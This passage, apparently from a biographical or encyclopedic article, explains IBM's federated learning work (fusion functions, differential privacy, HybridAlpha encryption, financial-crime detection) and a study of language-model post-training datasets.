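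Privacy law was one reason. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the US health privacy law HIPAA limit what companies may do with personal data, and many such laws also limit where companies may store it. A company with customer databases in several countries may therefore be unable to combine even its own records. Secrecy between organisations was another reason. Banks share an interest in catching money launderers, and medical institutions share an interest in improving diagnosis, but they will not hand each other their records. Some data is also too large or too scattered to move cheaply, such as data in telephone network switches or records spread over several cloud services.

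### One training round

In the white paper, a training round is an exchange between the aggregator, which is the server that runs the process, and the participants, which hold the data:

1. The aggregator sends each participant a query. For a neural network, the query contains the model's current weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
2. Each participant starts from those weights, trains on its own data and returns an update, usually its new weights.
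3. The aggregator combines the updates with a fusion function. The result is the model for the next round.

Participant i returns the update rᵢ = L(q, Dᵢ), where q is the query, Dᵢ is the participant's data and L is the local training. The fusion function F combines the updates into the new model, M = F(r₁, …, rₙ). The rounds continue until the model is accurate enough or the process reaches a set limit.

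Suppose three banks train a fraud detector together. After local training, one of its weights is 0.2 at the first bank, 0.4 at the second and 0.9 at the third. The simplest fusion function is a plain average:

(0.2 + 0.4 + 0.9) ÷ 3 = 0.5

If the banks hold 100, 100 and 800 records, the aggregator can weight the average by those numbers:

(100 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.4 + 800 × 0.9) ÷ 1,000 = 0.78

The weighted version counts every record equally, so the largest bank dominates. It also requires each bank to reveal how many records it has, which some may not be allowed to do. IBM's framework offered both versions.

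One bad update can ruin either average. If the third bank sent 90 instead of 0.9, the plain average would jump to 30.2. The framework therefore included fusion functions that resist outliers, such as the median, which would stay at 0.4.

Participants do the heavy computation when training a neural network, but for some other models, such as decision trees, the aggregator does it. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions. To build one, each participant only counts how many of its records fit each possible answer, and the aggregator adds up the counts and chooses the next question.

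### What the updates reveal

In federated learning, participants keep their records and share only model updates, but the updates can still reveal what is in the records. In *HybridAlpha*, Xu, Baracaldo and colleagues (2019) gave the example of a model that classifies texts by the words they contain. Training changes only the weights for words that occur in a participant's texts, so anyone who sees the update can tell which words those were. By querying a hospital's finished model, an attacker may also be able to work out whether a particular person was a patient there. Researchers are still working on both problems. In *Federated Learning*, Correia, Silva and colleagues (2025) proposed a new encryption scheme because updates still leak information.

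Even if the three banks see only the average, 0.5, the first two can pool their values and calculate the third bank's as 3 × 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.9. The banks therefore need to add random noise to their updates as well as hide them.

Differential privacy is the standard way to decide how much noise is enough. It requires that for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results of a procedure K:

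Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can make a result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance, δ. With ε at 0.5, the factor is about 1.65. A smaller ε gives more privacy but needs more noise, which makes the model less accurate.

*A Hybrid Approach to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2018), by Truex, Steinke and colleagues including Ludwig and Baracaldo, presents a way to protect participants' privacy with less noise. If ten participants each add enough noise to protect themselves alone, the total has about ten times the variance it needs. If encryption hides the individual updates and reveals only their total, each participant can add just a share of the noise. But colluding participants can subtract their own noise from the total, so the honest participants' noise must be enough on its own. The reduction in noise therefore depends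 on how many participants are trustworthy.

Truex and colleagues tested this on the MNIST digits with ten participants, assuming none colluded. The table shows the F1-score, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both false alarms and misses.

| ε | Each participant adds full noise | Hybrid approach | All data in one place, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.723 | 0.90 | about 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.864 | 0.957 | 0.960 |
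| 8 | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.973 |

The hybrid approach helped most where the privacy requirement was strictest. It was slow because the participants had to help decrypt the total in every round, and it could not handle a participant dropping out partway.

### HybridAlpha

Xu, Ludwig and colleagues designed HybridAlpha to fix both problems. They assumed an aggregator that follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. Some participants may collude, but more than half must be honest. The design also needs an independent authority that everyone trusts to manage the encryption keys, and for banks they suggested a central bank.

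The authority first gives each participant an encryption key. In every round, the participants train, add their share of the noise, encrypt their updates and send them to the aggregator. The aggregator then requests a key from the authority for one specific calculation, such as the average of the three banks' updates. With this technique, called functional encryption, the key reveals the result, here about 0.5, but not the individual updates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9.

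A dishonest aggregator could request a weight of 1 for the third bank and 0 for the others, which would expose the third bank's update with too little noise to protect it. The authority therefore refuses any request that covers too few participants or weights them unequally. As published, this rule would also block the average of 0.78 in the earlier example, which needs weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8.

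If a participant drops out, the aggregator can request a key that covers the rest, as long as enough remain. The authority also prepares spare keys at the start, so new participants can join without disturbing the others.

Xu and colleagues tested HybridAlpha with ten participants, each holding 6,000 MNIST images, and a neural network with 118,110 parameters. Encrypting one participant's update took about 4 seconds, compared with about 35 for the 2018 hybrid approach. Decryption took about 30 seconds instead of 88. Compared with the hybrid approach and a second encrypted system, HybridAlpha reduced training time by 68 per cent and data transfer by 92 per cent on average. The test ran on one machine, so the times leave out network delays, which would probably have slowed the older systems more because they send more messages per round.

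The noise added for privacy still reduced accuracy to some extent. HybridAlpha also did not protect against poisoning, because Xu and colleagues excluded malicious updates from the problem. A user could not simply take the median of the updates as a safeguard, because the aggregator would have to compare individual updates, which the encryption hides.

The trusted authority is the other weak point. *Balancing Privacy-Quality-Efficiency in Federated Learning through Round-Based Interleaving of Protection Techniques* (2026) criticises HybridAlpha for depending on one. But doing without one can be slow. In that paper's tests, a decentralised form of functional encryption took more than 3,000 times as long to encrypt an update as a current form of homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stays encrypted. Ludwig co-wrote a 2022 paper, *DeTrust-FL*, on protecting privacy when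 trust is decentralised.

### Banks and a payment network

HybridAlpha works when every participant holds the same kind of record about different people, as three banks might. Financial crime is harder to handle because a payment network has the transaction records, while the banks have the details of the accounts behind them. The data is then split both between banks with different customers and between organisations with different information about the same payment.

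A joint US and UK prize challenge set this problem. Entrants had to detect anomalies in synthetic payments using synthetic account details such as credit scores, according to *data distribution in privacy preserving federated learning* (2024), a British government article by the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning over Vertically and Horizontally Partitioned Data* (Kadhe, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes IBM's entry. It trains a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose combined answers are more reliable than any one tree's. Encryption protects the data during training, and noise protects it when someone uses the finished model. If all sides follow the protocol, the banks learn nothing sensitive about the network's transactions, and the network learns only the predicted labels.

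The system won second prize in the first phase of the US challenge. The prize is good evidence that experts found the design convincing, but weaker evidence that it would work for real banks, because the challenge data was synthetic. Researchers are still working on the problem. In *HybridFL*, Khan, ten Thij and colleagues (2026) proposed another method for the same arrangement of banks and a transaction holder.

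### Collaborators, the product and the book

Yi Zhou, a research staff member at IBM, and Baracaldo co-wrote both privacy papers, the white paper and the 2023 paper with Ludwig. Ali Anwar worked on all but the 2023 paper. IBM Research lists Zhou among Ludwig's top collaborators. The privacy papers' first authors were Stacey Truex from Georgia Tech and Runhua Xu from the University of Pittsburgh. Xu did the work as an intern at Almaden. Swanand Kadhe, the 2023 paper's first author, later worked with Ludwig on data for language models.

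The group also worked on questions other than privacy. The CSAuthors bibliography lists papers on bias in federated models, on participants whose computers and data differ widely, and on choosing training settings without many trial runs.

According to Akademibokhandeln, IBM had built the framework into Watson Machine Learning, its commercial service for training and running models, by 2022. IBM renamed the service watsonx.ai Runtime in November 2024 (IBM, *What's new*, 2024) and was still adding features to it in July 2026.

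Federated learning did not last as long. On 25 July 2025, IBM announced in *What's new for watsonx as a Service* (2025) that it would remove the feature from its cloud services on 10 September. It gave no reason. Customers can also install IBM's software on their own machines. In June 2026, IBM's help page for that version listed federated learning as deprecated since release 5.1.2 and due for removal.

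Ludwig and Baracaldo edited *Federated Learning: A Comprehensive Overview of Methods and Applications*, which Springer published in 2022. Ludwig also co-wrote at least three of its chapters: the introduction, one on fairness, and one on how institutions can work together to detect financial crime.

### Data for language models

Ludwig's publications turned to language models in 2024, when he co-authored *Granite Code Models*, which introduced a family of open models for computer code. Authorship alone does not show which part of the models he worked on. According to *Granite Embedding R2 Models* (2025), IBM later reused a subset of the code from their training data to train models that convert text and code into lists of numbers so that a search system can compare them. Ludwig now manages IBM's Granite Data Platforms unit.

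*Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 Models* (2026), a more recent IBM report, describes some of what managing such data involves. IBM put all the models' training data through a technical, business and governance review. Reviewers recorded each dataset's contents, licence and usage restrictions, and checked for sensitive material such as personal information. This is IBM's practice and is not evidence of Ludwig's own contribution.

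His other 2024 paper on the subject, *Towards Collecting Royalties for Copyrighted Data for Generative Models*, appeared at a web services conference. It concerns how copyright owners could be paid when developers train generative models on their material. The "towards" in the title suggests an early proposal rather than a working payment system.

### "Fixing It in Post"

The best-documented part of this work is a study of post-training data, the examples developers use to teach a language model to follow instructions after it has learned from a large body of text. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) compared two open datasets that developers had built differently. Ludwig was the fifth of six authors, and the first author was at the Technical University of Munich.

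One dataset, Tulu, has about 940,000 examples, 95 per cent of which consist of a single question and answer. It concentrates on mathematics, factual questions and code. The other, SmolTalk, has about 1.1 million examples, 70 per cent of which are longer conversations. It contains more editing, creative writing and advice.

Djuhera and colleagues used another language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to grade the examples with a set of prompts called Magpie. The model sorted each example into one of 12 types of task and rated the user's request from "very poor" to "excellent". It rated replies in longer conversations from 0 to 5, and single replies on a different scale. Magpie originally examined only the first exchange of a conversation, so the team changed it to cover the whole conversation. The model rated more than 80 per cent of the requests in both datasets "good" or "excellent".

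Keeping only the best examples did not work well. Djuhera and colleagues tried it on samples of about 100,000 examples from each dataset, which left about 80,000. A Llama model trained on these averaged 48.33 per cent across 14 tests, below the 48.88 per cent it achieved with the SmolTalk sample alone. The strict filter had removed too many examples of some tasks. For example, requests for information made up 25 per cent of Tulu and 20 per cent of SmolTalk but only 12 per cent of the selection.

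They then relaxed the quality thresholds slightly to bring back about 3,000 examples of the missing kinds. The average rose to 48.55 per cent, still just below SmolTalk's. The same method, applied to the full datasets, produced TuluTalk, a mixture of 808,000 examples that is 14 per cent smaller than Tulu and 27 per cent smaller than SmolTalk.

The table shows the average scores, in per cent, of two models after training on each full dataset:

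| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | SmolLM2-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No post-training | 41.74 | 31.13 |
| Tulu | 50.32 | 35.16 |
| SmolTalk | 51.38 | 35.49 |
| TuluTalk | 51.62 | 35.89 |

TuluTalk came first on both models, but it led SmolTalk by only 0.24 points on one and 0.40 on the other, and it did worse than Tulu on the Llama model's coding tests. The safest reading is that the smaller dataset did about as well as the larger ones, so using it still saves computing time.

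Djuhera and colleagues went further and concluded that the quality of the examples, more than their quantity, drives the gains. Their main comparison cannot establish this because it tests TuluTalk against each source dataset separately, not against a random mixture of the two. Some of the gain may come from combining datasets with different strengths, regardless of the quality scores. The detailed results also give identical figures for two tests, GPQA and MuSR, which must be a copying error. The published averages do not fit the duplicated figures, so the error probably did not affect the averages.
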